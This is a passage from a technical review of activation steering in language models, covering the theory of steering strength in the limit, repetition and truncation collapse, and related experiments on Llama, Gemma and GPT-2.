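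Steering with two or eight features was only marginally better than steering with one. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, and the concept score went down slightly. Louapre thinks the eight features may have been redundant, or that the noisy scores may have kept the search from finding the best combination.

This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. The related features Templeton and colleagues had in mind would here be those for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, but Louapre had discarded these in favour of features for the Eiffel Tower itself. Steering with eight features for the same concept doesn't recreate the activations that an ordinary text about a trip to Paris would produce.

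### Twice the maximum or ten times

Louapre's feature reached at most 4.77 on ordinary text, and his best steering strength, 8.5, is 1.8 times that. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, and a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times. For Louapre's feature, those multiples would be about 48 and 24. On Neuronpedia, he found that almost anything above 20 gave gibberish, and he couldn't tell how Anthropic had used such high values without breaking the model.

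Model size may explain why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated stronger steering than Llama. Anthropic describes Sonnet as much larger than the models researchers usually steer, and the larger Llama in Hao and colleagues' tests also tolerated stronger steering. A larger model has more dimensions and may be better at keeping the question and the grammar separate from the added concept. But Sonnet and Llama also differ in their training, their SAEs and many other ways.

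Anthropic may also have had a better feature. Its SAE had 34 million features, while Louapre found only one clear candidate at layer 15. Jørgensen and Hansen provide some evidence that the choice of feature matters. They matched features from SAEs for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench had used one setting for all features. On several forums, steering did almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. Features chosen at random, with their Neuronpedia labels, did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

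Some of that improvement may come from simpler labels, since prompting with the new labels also did better than before. The scores measure how good the text is at the best strength, not how far past its natural maximum a feature can be steered before the text breaks down. Even with their improved method, Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage". A lucky choice of bridge feature is also unlikely to be the whole explanation if the units are the same, because steering with the 29 other features that Anthropic later tested in the same model did little harm up to a strength of 5.

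Clamping looks like the weakest explanation, because it hardly differs from addition at such high values. Clamping Louapre's feature at 48 would still add at least 43 at every token, more than twice the strength at which his model almost always broke down.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks from the multiples. The highest natural activation of Louapre's feature is about 32 per cent of the activation's length, so 10 times the maximum is a relative strength of 3.2. If the bridge feature's maximum were 5 per cent of the activation's length in Sonnet, 10 times the maximum would be a relative strength of 0.5, almost the same as Louapre's best setting. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the percentage. Nobody has tested the other explanations either. Testing them would require steering towards the same concept in models of several sizes, with more than one feature in each and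 with both clamping and addition.

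## What happens in the limit: a proof and tests on eleven models

Louapre's model stopped mentioning the Eiffel Tower and started to loop once the steering strength passed about 10. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov et al., ICML 2026) derives how a simplified language model behaves at every strength, then proves what a real transformer's output tends towards as the strength goes to infinity. In that limit, the model draws every next token from the same fixed set of probabilities, regardless of the prompt or what it has already written. The paper also compares the theory with eleven real models of 9 million to 8 billion parameters.

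### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers, attention or normalisation. Each context (the text so far) gets its own vector h, which training can set freely, and a matrix W turns that vector into logits, Wh. The reasoning is that large models are flexible enough to fit almost any training data, so for some purposes we can ignore how they compute h.

The language it learns is also simple. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and all the tokens in a context come from the same concept. The paper's example has nine tokens (three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters), so a context could be "aab" or "ABB". The next token can come from any concept, but each token is more likely after a context of its own concept. The paper assumes the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

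Real concepts don't divide up the vocabulary like this. "Bridge" belongs to engineering, card games and dentistry, and sarcasm has no words of its own. The toy language also has no grammar, so it can't show how strong steering breaks grammar.

The steering vector is a difference of means, taken between contexts that belong to the target concept (a set P) and the same number that do not (a set N). For each token z, Taimeskhanov and colleagues define a number M(z), which they call its log-odds:

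M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over P − average of log p(z | context) over N

If "joyful" has a probability of 0.02 after every context in P and 0.002 after every context in N, its log-odds are log 10, or about 2.3. Tokens of the target concept always have positive log-odds in this model, and all other tokens have log-odds of zero or less.

Because W acts linearly, adding αv to h adds α times the difference between the average logits for P and for N. In a perfectly trained model that difference is M(z), apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. The logit of each token therefore changes in a straight line with slope M(z), and the steered probability is

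p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the weight of "joyful" by 10, before the division by the new total.

### Most tokens rise, peak and fall

As the strength grows, a joyful word can become more likely and then less likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the token whose logit rises fastest eventually takes most of the total. Suppose there are only three tokens. "The" has a logit of 3 with slope 0, "joyful" starts at 0 with slope 1, and "ecstatic" starts at −2 with slope 1.5.

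| Strength α | "the" | "joyful" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.845 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.987 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.119 | 0.880 | 0.999 |

As the steering strength increases, "joyful" at first becomes more likely and "the" less likely. The probability of "joyful" peaks at a strength of about 3.8, and then "ecstatic" overtakes it, although "ecstatic" began as the least likely of the three.

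The general rule comes from differentiating the formula:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄(α))

Here M̄(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above this average and loses it afterwards. The average always increases, since steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with higher log-odds. So each token's probability peaks once, at the strength where the average reaches the token's log-odds. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which keep gaining probability as strength increases, and those with the lowest, which keep losing it. This is Theorem 3.3 in the paper, which also shows that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. Many tokens outside the concept are already past their peak at zero strength, so any positive steering makes them less likely.

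The pattern of rise and fall occurs whenever logits change linearly at different rates, even if words aren't divided into concepts. The proof uses the assumption about concepts to show that the tokens whose logits rise fastest belong to the target.

The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. If a different prompt gives "the" a starting logit of 5 instead of 3, "joyful" peaks at a strength of about 5.1 instead of 3.8. At 3.8, "the" still has a probability of 64 per cent. Similarly, Louapre's model needed a higher strength for a question about business ideas than for "Who are you?". This account would explain the difference if ordinary words start with a bigger lead on the business question.

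### The concept wins while its vocabulary shrinks

In the table, the combined probability of the two joy words rises all the way, even while "joyful" falls. Theorem 3.6 proves this for the target concept in general. If F is the total probability of the concept's tokens, then

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

where r is the starting value and ν(α) grows with the strength. It grows at a rate equal to the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside, which is always positive for the target. The result is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1.

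*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar curve in a different way. It treats an activation as a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors and finds that the left-hand side changes exactly linearly with steering strength. In the three-token example, the left-hand side rises by about 1.1 per unit of strength at first and by 1.4 later, because the steeper word comes to dominate the concept. The two accounts therefore agree on the curve's shape but not on how symmetrical it should be.

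The probability of every other concept eventually falls to zero, because the tokens with the highest log-odds all belong to the target and end up with all the probability. The paper's commentary describes a return to the unsteered value for concepts whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds, but the formula and the proof give zero for these too.

A model's output can therefore collapse even when the concept probability is high. At a strength of 8, a check for joyful words would find them nearly every time, but 88 per cent of the words would be "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that intermediate strengths work best, where the model favours target words but still has several to choose from.

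To measure overall damage, they use the model's cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Theorem 3.8 gives the increase at small strengths:

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ V α²

V is the variance of M(z) among the plausible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the curve is level there. Halving a weak steering strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. Steering also does little damage in contexts where all the plausible next tokens have about the same log-odds, because it hardly changes their relative probabilities.

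The approximation soon becomes inaccurate as the steering strength increases. In the three-token example, it gives an increase of 0.03 at a strength of 1 (the true value is 0.04) and 1.9 at a strength of 8 (the true value is 6.6).

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes overall performance worse. That follows for a perfectly trained model, but a real model has some remaining error, which a small amount of steering could happen to reduce. Cross-entropy can also rise without the text breaking down. A model steered towards joy can write fluently about it and still have higher cross-entropy, because it is worse at predicting a web page about plumbing.

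### Letting the strength go to infinity in a real transformer

Real transformers have layers that transform the steering vector, so their logits don't change in straight lines. But at the extreme, normalisation makes them simple again. Suppose we add αv to the residual stream at layer ℓ. Every later layer adds something to the stream, so the last activation is

h_L = h_ℓ + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. It depends on α, because those layers read the steered stream.

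R(α) can't grow without limit, however. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. In models that divide by the root mean square, this copy is

LN(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

times a set of fixed weights, where d is the number of entries in the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so before those weights the copy always has a length of 64, whether h has a length of 15 or 15 million. Attention multiplies such copies by fixed matrices and averages them, and the feed-forward network computes a continuous function of a vector of limited length. Neither can produce an output above some fixed size, and the number of layers is fixed too.

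Meanwhile αv keeps growing. If h_ℓ and R(α) together never exceed a length of 50, then once αv has a length of 5,000 they amount to at most 1 per cent of it. The last activation then points almost exactly along v. The final normalisation throws away its length and keeps its direction, so the logits y tend to a fixed value:

y(α) → LN(v) Wᵀ

This result is Proposition 4.1, and W now denotes the model's unembedding matrix. The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt. For large negative strengths, −v replaces v.

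The argument holds only if the model normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward step. *Angular Steering* (2025) lists Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among the models built this way, and all three are widely used in steering research. In older models that also subtract the mean, the entries of v must not all be equal, because the subtraction would then remove v completely.

The proposition also assumes that steering adds a non-zero vector at every token position. At an unsteered position, the activation keeps its ordinary length and no steering vector outweighs the text. Steered positions can still affect it through attention, but attention passes on only information computed from their normalised activations, so their effect is bounded however large α is. If someone steers only the prompt, the model's later words can still depend on the text. This may be one reason why methods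 that steer only a few positions can sometimes use very large strengths and still produce readable prose.

### One set of probabilities for every step

The proposition is about a single next token. Extending it to a whole reply is an inference, and requires steering each newly generated token as well. The model then uses the same probabilities at every step, because the words it has already written no longer affect them.

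Suppose that, in the limit, steering with a joy vector gives "happiness" a probability of 40 per cent, "joyful" 25, "laughter" 20 and "ecstatic" 15. Greedy decoding picks "happiness" every time, producing a perfect loop. Sampling produces something like "joyful happiness happiness laughter", a list of likely words in no particular order. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "happiness" to 56 per cent, which brings the output closer to the loop. The same state of the model would count as repetition collapse under greedy decoding and as grammatical breakdown under sampling.

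In the limit, repeating a word has no effect on its probability, so this kind of loop differs from self-reinforcing repetition, where a phrase becomes more likely each time it appears. The loop also doesn't require the later layers to malfunction on strange inputs, because at that steering strength their output barely affects the prediction.

A repetition penalty could help to show whether a model has reached the limit. Suppose the four most probable tokens have fixed logits of 20, 19, 18.5 and 15, and the penalty is 1.1. Greedy decoding writes the first three tokens once each, which lowers their logits to 18.2, 17.3 and 16.8. It then returns to the first token and repeats it forever. In the limit, a mild penalty should therefore produce a very short list followed by a loop. When Louapre added a penalty at a strength of 8.5, the text became more fluent, so his model had not reached the limit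 at that strength.

### The eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a one-layer GPT that they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, one Llama 2 model and one Mistral model. For the main experiments, they chose twelve concepts, including joy, evil, coding and mathematics. To compute each difference of means, they had a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 texts expressing the concept, and had the model to be steered write 500 texts from an empty prompt for comparison.

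The plots cover the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200 for each model and concept. Most of these tokens rose, peaked and fell in probability as the steering strength increased, while a few kept rising. With steering at middle or late layers, most of the words that ended up with the highest probability were obviously related to the concept.

| Steered concept | Some of the most likely next words at α = 200 |
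|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Evil | horrifying, destruction, murderous, deadly |
| Mathematics | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Apathetic | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
| Lying | absurd, thieves, truth, spiritual |

Sampling in the limit should produce lists like these, though the words for lying fit much less well. Steering at early layers gave fewer related words. The choice of tokens also limits what the plots can show about Theorem 3.3, because the theorem covers the whole vocabulary and the researchers picked eight tokens that have high probability under the strongest steering.

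Theorem 3.3 also implies that the winning tokens should be those with the highest log-odds. In the real models, this held when the researchers steered at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers. That makes sense, because only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the final layer, so steering there is close to the toy model. After an intermediate layer, the rest of the network can change which tokens the vector makes more likely.

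The toy model's logits also grow without limit as steering gets stronger, so one token (or several in a tie) ends up with all the probability, whereas a transformer's logits settle at finite values, so several tokens can keep some probability. Plots from a February 2026 talk on the work by Taimeskhanov and colleagues are consistent with this. For the concept "evil", no token's probability rose by as much as 0.8 in GPT-2, or by as much as 0.6 in Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 8B.

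To test the S-shaped curve, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. One related word was enough for the concept to count as present, even if the text made no sense. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the prediction was only "partially verified (more often true than false)", according to the appendix. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and steering at early layers gave erratic results.

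Some curves dipped in the middle. At certain steering strengths, the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated into punctuation before concept words took over at higher strengths. The toy model gives no reason to expect this, since punctuation doesn't belong to any target concept. A model can therefore break down well before the limit, and in a different way than it does at the limit.

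The judge's scoring caused part of the dip. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, weak steering produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge scored as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of this early spike, and the curve looked more like an S.

The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy formed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and reached a plateau at large strengths. The toy model has no plateau because its logits keep growing, so the plateau is evidence for Proposition 4.1 in particular. The evidence is indirect, since cross-entropy could level off for other reasons. A more direct test would be to give a strongly steered model two unrelated prompts and compare its next-token probabilities.

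The plateau is also very high. The plot axes in the talk go up to a cross-entropy increase of 30 for GPT-2 and 40 for Gemma 3 1B. Guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a total cross-entropy of only about 10.8. A model in this state predicts ordinary text much worse than random guessing would, because it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens that are almost always wrong.

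### Do the repeated Es come from the limit?

The string of Es from the Eiffel Tower Llama looks like the output of a model drawing from one fixed set of probabilities. The proposition applies to any non-zero vector, including an SAE feature, so we can ask which tokens the feature used here should favour at infinite strength. "E" is not on Neuronpedia's list of the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The list includes "lump", "stalk", an opening brace and fragments of Turkish, Thai and Persian.

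The values are also almost equal, at 0.06 to 0.07. Normalisation scales the direction up to a length of 64, which turns 0.07 into a logit of about 4.5. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, mostly with logits near zero, so the top token has a probability of less than 0.1 per cent. If this estimate is right, sampling at infinite strength would produce unrelated fragments in many scripts rather than a loop. The estimate is rough because Neuronpedia's list may leave out the fixed weights in the final normalisation, and including them could change the ranking and make some tokens much more likely.

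The contrast with the joy and evil vectors may come from the kind of feature used. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an output score, which measures how well the tokens its direction promotes match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering. The Eiffel Tower feature would probably score low, because its direction promotes words like "lump" and "stalk", which don't appear in text that describes the model as a large metal structure. A feature with a high score might have given Louapre a wider usable range, and its loops would be more likely to resemble the output in the limit.

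The probabilities can also become fixed at strengths too low for the vector to outweigh what the later layers add. Once the activations at every position point nearly along v, each later layer receives almost the same input whatever the prompt is, so it adds almost the same output. Those layers turn this feature into words about the tower, so they could well favour "E", the first token of "Eiffel". But at a strength of 12, where Louapre's model was already looping, the original content of the activation still has about 78 per cent of its size at the steered layer, so the prompt could still have had plenty of influence.

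Someone with the model could check this in an afternoon. One matrix multiplication with the model's final weights gives the limiting logits, which would show where "E" ranks. They could then run the model at a strength of 12 on unrelated prompts and compare the probabilities for the first token of each reply. If these are nearly identical and "E" is always the most likely token, the prompt has stopped mattering. If the replies start differently and turn into Es after a sentence or two, self-reinforcing repetition is a better explanation. At a strength of several thousand, the model should replace the Es with whichever token has the highest limiting logit.

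Louapre's concept score fell at high strength, while in Theorem 3.6 the concept's share only rises. Both can be true, because the theorem defines a concept as the set of tokens that are more likely in texts about it. "E" would count as part of the Eiffel Tower concept because it is more common in texts about the tower than elsewhere.

### How far away the limit is

Proposition 4.1 doesn't give the strength at which the limit begins, but activation lengths allow a rough estimate. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that activations in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5 per cent per layer. At that rate, they become about 2.9 times as long between the middle of its 48 layers and the end. A vector added at the middle with a relative strength of 1 is as long as the activation there, but only about a third as long as an ordinary activation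 at the end. It would need a relative strength of about 29 to be ten times as long as an ordinary activation at the end.

Most reported failures happen at strengths far below that. In Llama 3.1 8B, where activation length is roughly equal to the layer number, a strength of 12 at layer 15 is less than 40 per cent of the length at the last layer. At such strengths the prompt, the text so far and the later layers all still affect the next token, and the proposition does not specify how. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested strengths up to α = 200, or 2,000 when they scaled the steering vector to length one, but we can't convert these into relative strengths without the activation lengths.

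Experiments at moderate steering strengths support one step of the proof, that layers respond to an activation's direction and hardly to its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well from normalised activations as from the originals, while activation length alone was almost useless. Shrinking steered activations back to their length before steering also changed the models' behaviour little with ordinary vector addition.

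But the activation's length mattered when they steered strongly. They turned every activation until its cosine with the steering direction was 0.7, which corresponds to a relative strength of about 1 for a perpendicular vector. Making the turned activation 20 per cent longer, instead of keeping its original length, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. Another possible explanation comes from the formula for the last activation. Lengthening the activation leaves the next layer's normalised input unchanged, so that layer adds the same output as before, but this output makes up a smaller share of the last activation. If the later layers were adding harmful output in response to an unfamiliar direction, diluting it would improve the text. That would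 fit the off-distribution hypothesis at moderate strengths, even though the loops and word lists at the extreme can be explained without it.

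## Loops and cut-off answers in Llama 3.1 8B

Under strong steering, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can repeat itself, as in Louapre's strings of Es, or stop after writing almost nothing. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study from ICML 2026, tested the model on seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment, using free-form answers. It classifies the failures as repetition collapse or truncation collapse and sets numerical criteria for each.

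Loops and cut-off answers need separate criteria, because counting repeats misses a one-word answer and counting words misses a loop. Average length can fail to reveal either problem, since a mix of near-empty answers and long loops can have the same average as normal answers.

Collapse began abruptly in these experiments. Its onset depended on the strength of steering, the behaviour being steered, and whether the steering was towards or away from that behaviour.

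Because the breakdown starts abruptly, it is risky to pick a steering strength from a few trials. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) leaves the CAA method unchanged and studies how to choose and validate a usable range of strengths. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with vectors built from SAE features. Perplexity stayed level at low strengths, then rose sharply along with repetition. By then the effect on the target behaviour was levelling off, so stronger steering mostly added damage.

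### How a loop keeps itself going

Language models also loop without steering, especially under greedy decoding and when a question asks for a long list. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely. Attention is one cause. In "the light the light the", attention at the last "the" can retrieve "light", the word that followed each earlier "the", and raise its logit. Each repetition adds another example of "light" following "the". Training text probably contributes too, because a song that has repeated a line five times often repeats it again.

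An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce an abrupt collapse. Suppose a phrase has just appeared, the model has a 5 per cent chance of repeating it immediately, and each repetition triples the odds of another. After one repetition, the chance of a second is 14 per cent. After two, the chance of a third is 32 per cent, and after six, the chance of a seventh is 97 per cent. A loop that gets this far will probably continue, but the chance that the first appearance leads to an endless loop is about 1 in 1,100.

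Suppose steering adds 1.1 to the phrase's logit in every round, which triples the odds throughout. This has the same effect as starting one repetition further along and makes an endless loop 20 times as likely. An answer also has many places where a loop could start, and the last column assumes 50.

| Added to the logit | Endless loop from one phrase | Endless loop somewhere in the answer |
|---|---|---|
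| 0 | 0.09% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 1.9% | 61% |
| 2.2 | 14% | Over 99% |

A modest, steady increase in the logit takes the model from occasional loops to almost certain ones. This calculation doesn't assume that the layers malfunction at some critical strength. The odds won't triple exactly in real models, and the growth must level off at some point, but any process in which each repetition makes the next more likely will tend to have a steep onset.

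### Features that make a model repeat itself

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that cause repetition in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

To find the layers that matter most, Yao and colleagues first measured how strongly each layer's activation favoured a repeated word over an alternative. They used eight templates like "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", which a model can continue with "Jack" or with something else, such as "Jackson". They chose layers 24 and 29 in Llama, 22 and 24 in Gemma, and 9 and 11 in GPT-2, all in the later part of the models.

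Next, they strengthened the SAE features in those layers to between 1.5 and 2 times their original activation, had the model answer questions, and gave each answer a repeat score. They called a feature a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4, a threshold based on human judgements.

The repeat score measures how much of a text is made up of words that occur more than once. In its simplest version, "The cat sat on the mat" scores 0.33, because two of the six words are "the". Ordinary prose therefore scores well above zero, and these scores aren't comparable with the repetition rates for three-word sequences reported elsewhere in the literature.

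The table gives the scores for questions that ask for lists when the researchers changed all the repetition features in a layer at once. For comparison, they strengthened an equal number of other, random features.

| Model and layer | No change | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
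| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The increase under strengthening is less impressive than it looks, because Yao and colleagues chose these features for making the model repeat itself when strengthened, and the comparison features had failed the same test. The increase also suggests how few features are needed. In layer 29 of Llama, strengthening the most influential tenth of them raised the score to 0.48, more than half of the full effect.

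Suppression is better evidence because the researchers didn't select the features for it. If suppressing a feature makes an otherwise unsteered model repeat itself less, the feature probably contributes to ordinary repetition. Suppression clearly reduced repetition on list questions but barely did on simple factual ones, where there was little repetition to remove. On the factual questions, Llama's score at layer 29 went from 0.15 to 0.14.

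It is less certain how much suppression helps, because a second comparison showed a larger drop than the one in the table. Llama's repetition score on list questions fell from 0.26 with greedy decoding to 0.13 with the features suppressed. Its perplexity also fell, from 16.7 to 10.4, so suppression didn't reduce repetition by replacing loops with incoherent text.

Yao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist these features better. On simple factual questions, strengthening the features did raise Llama's score less than GPT-2's (by 0.24, compared with 0.32 to 0.37). But on list questions the increases were about the same, and GPT-2 ended with the highest score mainly because it started with the highest.

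The features that turned up repeatedly were about ordinary subjects, namely names, times and mathematics, rather than repetition itself. Perhaps they produce loops because lists of names, timetables and calculations reuse the same format line after line, which gives attention plenty to copy. Amplifying a topic doesn't always lead to a loop, though. A feature for political campaigns had the milder effect of making the model keep mentioning a "president", and it didn't count as a repetition feature.

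### Forced by steering or maintained by the text

A loop in a steered model has two possible explanations. The vector may raise the same token's logit so much at every step that the model picks it every time, whatever came before. Or steering may only start the loop, by making a phrase likely enough to appear two or three times, after which the repeated text keeps the loop going. At extreme strengths the first explanation must be right, since the output no longer depends on the preceding text. At the strengths people use in practice, either could be right.

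Experiments that steer only some of the tokens can help show whether steering forces the token or the text itself maintains the loop. The loop should stop soon after the steering does in the first case and continue in the second.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language, using the base version, which has no chat training. They built the steering vector from ten SAE features and added it at the sixteenth layer with a strength of 4. If activations at that layer are about as long as those Louapre measured in the Instruct version, the relative strength is about 0.25, which is weaker than any strength that disturbed his model. They varied how many tokens they steered while the model answered 200 general instructions.

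They chose the tokens to steer in several ways, including at random. Another method, called CLABS, measures how far the current activation already points in the desired direction, along with a running average over roughly the last five tokens. It is more likely to steer when the text has drifted away from the target.

| Tokens steered | Choice of tokens | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences |
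|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.4 | 0.01 |
| 20% | Random | 23.6 | 0.02 |
| 50% | Random | 27.8 | 0.04 |
| 80% | Random | 35.8 | 0.08 |
| 50% | CLABS | 22.3 | 0.01 |
| 80% | CLABS | 24.6 | 0.02 |
| All | | 36.9 | 0.08 |

Repetition rose as the researchers steered more tokens, chosen at random. To force a three-word sequence, steering has to act on at least three tokens in a row. This happens for about 1 per cent of sequences when the researchers steer 20 per cent of tokens, 13 per cent when they steer half, and 51 per cent when they steer 80 per cent. If forcing alone raised repetition, applying those shares to the extra repetition under full steering would give rates of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The actual rates were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08.

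Gaps in the steering therefore reduced repetition less than they should have if the model had to be steered at each repeated word. This is weak evidence that the text itself can sustain a loop across unsteered tokens. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the vector still affects unsteered tokens because attention there reads stored results from steered ones. The researchers also used a repetition penalty and rescaled each steered activation to its original length, both of which probably kept the loops mild.

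Steering a random 80 per cent of tokens caused as much repetition as steering all of them, but CLABS, which also steered 80 per cent, caused only a quarter as much. Most of the damage seems to come from steering tokens that are already close to the target. This is consistent with both explanations, since steering those tokens further could make a favoured word more likely than any other, or could add the one repetition that starts a loop.

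*A Coin Flip Per Token*, by many of the same researchers, also tested steering only the opening of an answer. The paper first describes this window as part of the prompt, but the token counts in its appendix fit a window of 32 or 64 generated tokens in answers of up to 128. In Gemma 2 2B, steering the first 32 tokens of 90 per cent of answers lowered the toxicity score by 0.23, compared with 0.26 for steering a random 87 per cent of all tokens. Steering only the opening was much less effective at making the model sound fearful, with a gain of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for random tokens. This may be because a calm start is enough to keep a text civil, while fear has to be expressed repeatedly.

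Steering only the early tokens also made collapse rarer in *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*. This would be expected if steering forces the repetition, because the push ends before most of the answer is written. It would also be expected if loops sustain themselves once started, because there are fewer steered tokens at which one could start. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the loops in the answers that still collapsed continued after steering stopped.

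Replies can also become more repetitive as a conversation goes on. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model, towards compassion while an unsteered copy played a distressed user. Over ten turns, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4 per cent to about 18 per cent. The researchers added the same vector throughout, so if it were simply forcing certain words, the first reply should have been about as repetitive as the last.

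Something therefore accumulates over the conversation, possibly the text or the stored results from steered tokens. The increase almost disappeared when the researchers steered only tokens whose activations lay on the uncompassionate side of a boundary, and pushed those near the boundary only slightly. As with CLABS, leaving alone the tokens that needed no correction prevented much of the repetition.

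### Switching steering off inside a loop

These experiments skip or stop steering by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the model is already looping. A more decisive test would wait for a loop, then remove the vector and recompute the stored results without it, so that the unsteered model had only the text to work from. This would be much like switching off Golden Gate Claude's clamp after the first paragraph.

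Someone could easily test this by copying a steered answer up to the middle of its loop, giving it to the unsteered model as the beginning of its own answer, and letting it continue. If the model carries on with "E E E E", the text is enough to maintain the loop. If it recovers and finishes the sentence, the vector was necessary to keep the loop going.

The probability of the repeated token would be more informative than the continuation, which depends on the decoding settings. If "E" has a probability of 99.9 per cent with steering and 98 per cent without it, steering adds little at this stage. If the probability without steering is only 10 per cent, steering accounts for most of the token's probability. Measuring both probabilities after 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions would show whether the loop can eventually continue without the vector. In the invented example above, where each repetition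 tripled the odds, this happened after about four repetitions, when the chance of another reached 81 per cent.

A second version would keep the stored results and turn steering off only for new tokens. If the loop continues here but stops when the results are recomputed, it depends on what the model stored while steering was on. The reverse test would replace the looped text with ordinary prose and leave steering on. If the model immediately returns to the same word, steering can produce that word without the looped text. If it writes normally for a few sentences and then loops again, the loop needs time to build up.

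If steering is forcing the loop, someone who detects it can lower the strength and let the model continue. If the loop maintains itself, lowering the strength is not enough, and the model first has to go back and delete the repeated text.

### Answers that end too soon or never end

A model finishes an answer by producing a special end-of-text token, which has a logit like every other token. Steering can raise or lower that logit, even if the vector is unrelated to answer length.

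Steering causes truncation collapse most directly by raising the logit of the end-of-text token. Suppose this token has a probability of 1 per cent after the first complete sentence. Adding 4.6 to its logit raises that to 50 per cent, and many answers will then stop after one sentence. At the very first word, the token's probability might be one in a million, and reaching 50 per cent would take an increase of 13.8. An almost empty answer therefore requires a much larger increase than a short one, unless steering also lowers the logits of all the usual opening words. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording the end-of-text probability at each step, with and without the vector.

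Steering can also make answers longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that strong compassion steering raised the average answer length of Llama 3.3 70B from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. If even one answer in ten had stopped at 360 tokens, the average could not have been higher than 958, so nearly all of them must have run into the limit. The average of 1,000 therefore mostly reflects the limit, and the answers might have been far longer without it.

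The lengthening seems specific to the combination of Llama 3.1 8B and the compassion vector. Honesty steering did not lengthen Llama's answers, and adding the same kind of compassion vector to Qwen3.6-27B did not lengthen its answers. Compassionate answers were also much longer than dismissive ones in Qwen, so that difference alone probably doesn't explain the effect in Llama. The effect would make sense if the Llama vector happened to lower the end-of-text logit.

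Loops may also partly explain the very long answers. Once a model starts repeating itself, each repetition makes the next more likely and tends to make the end-of-text token less likely, so a looping answer tends to run to the length limit. The average length can't show whether this happened, but the share of answers that reach the limit, together with their repetition rate, could.

### Why direction matters

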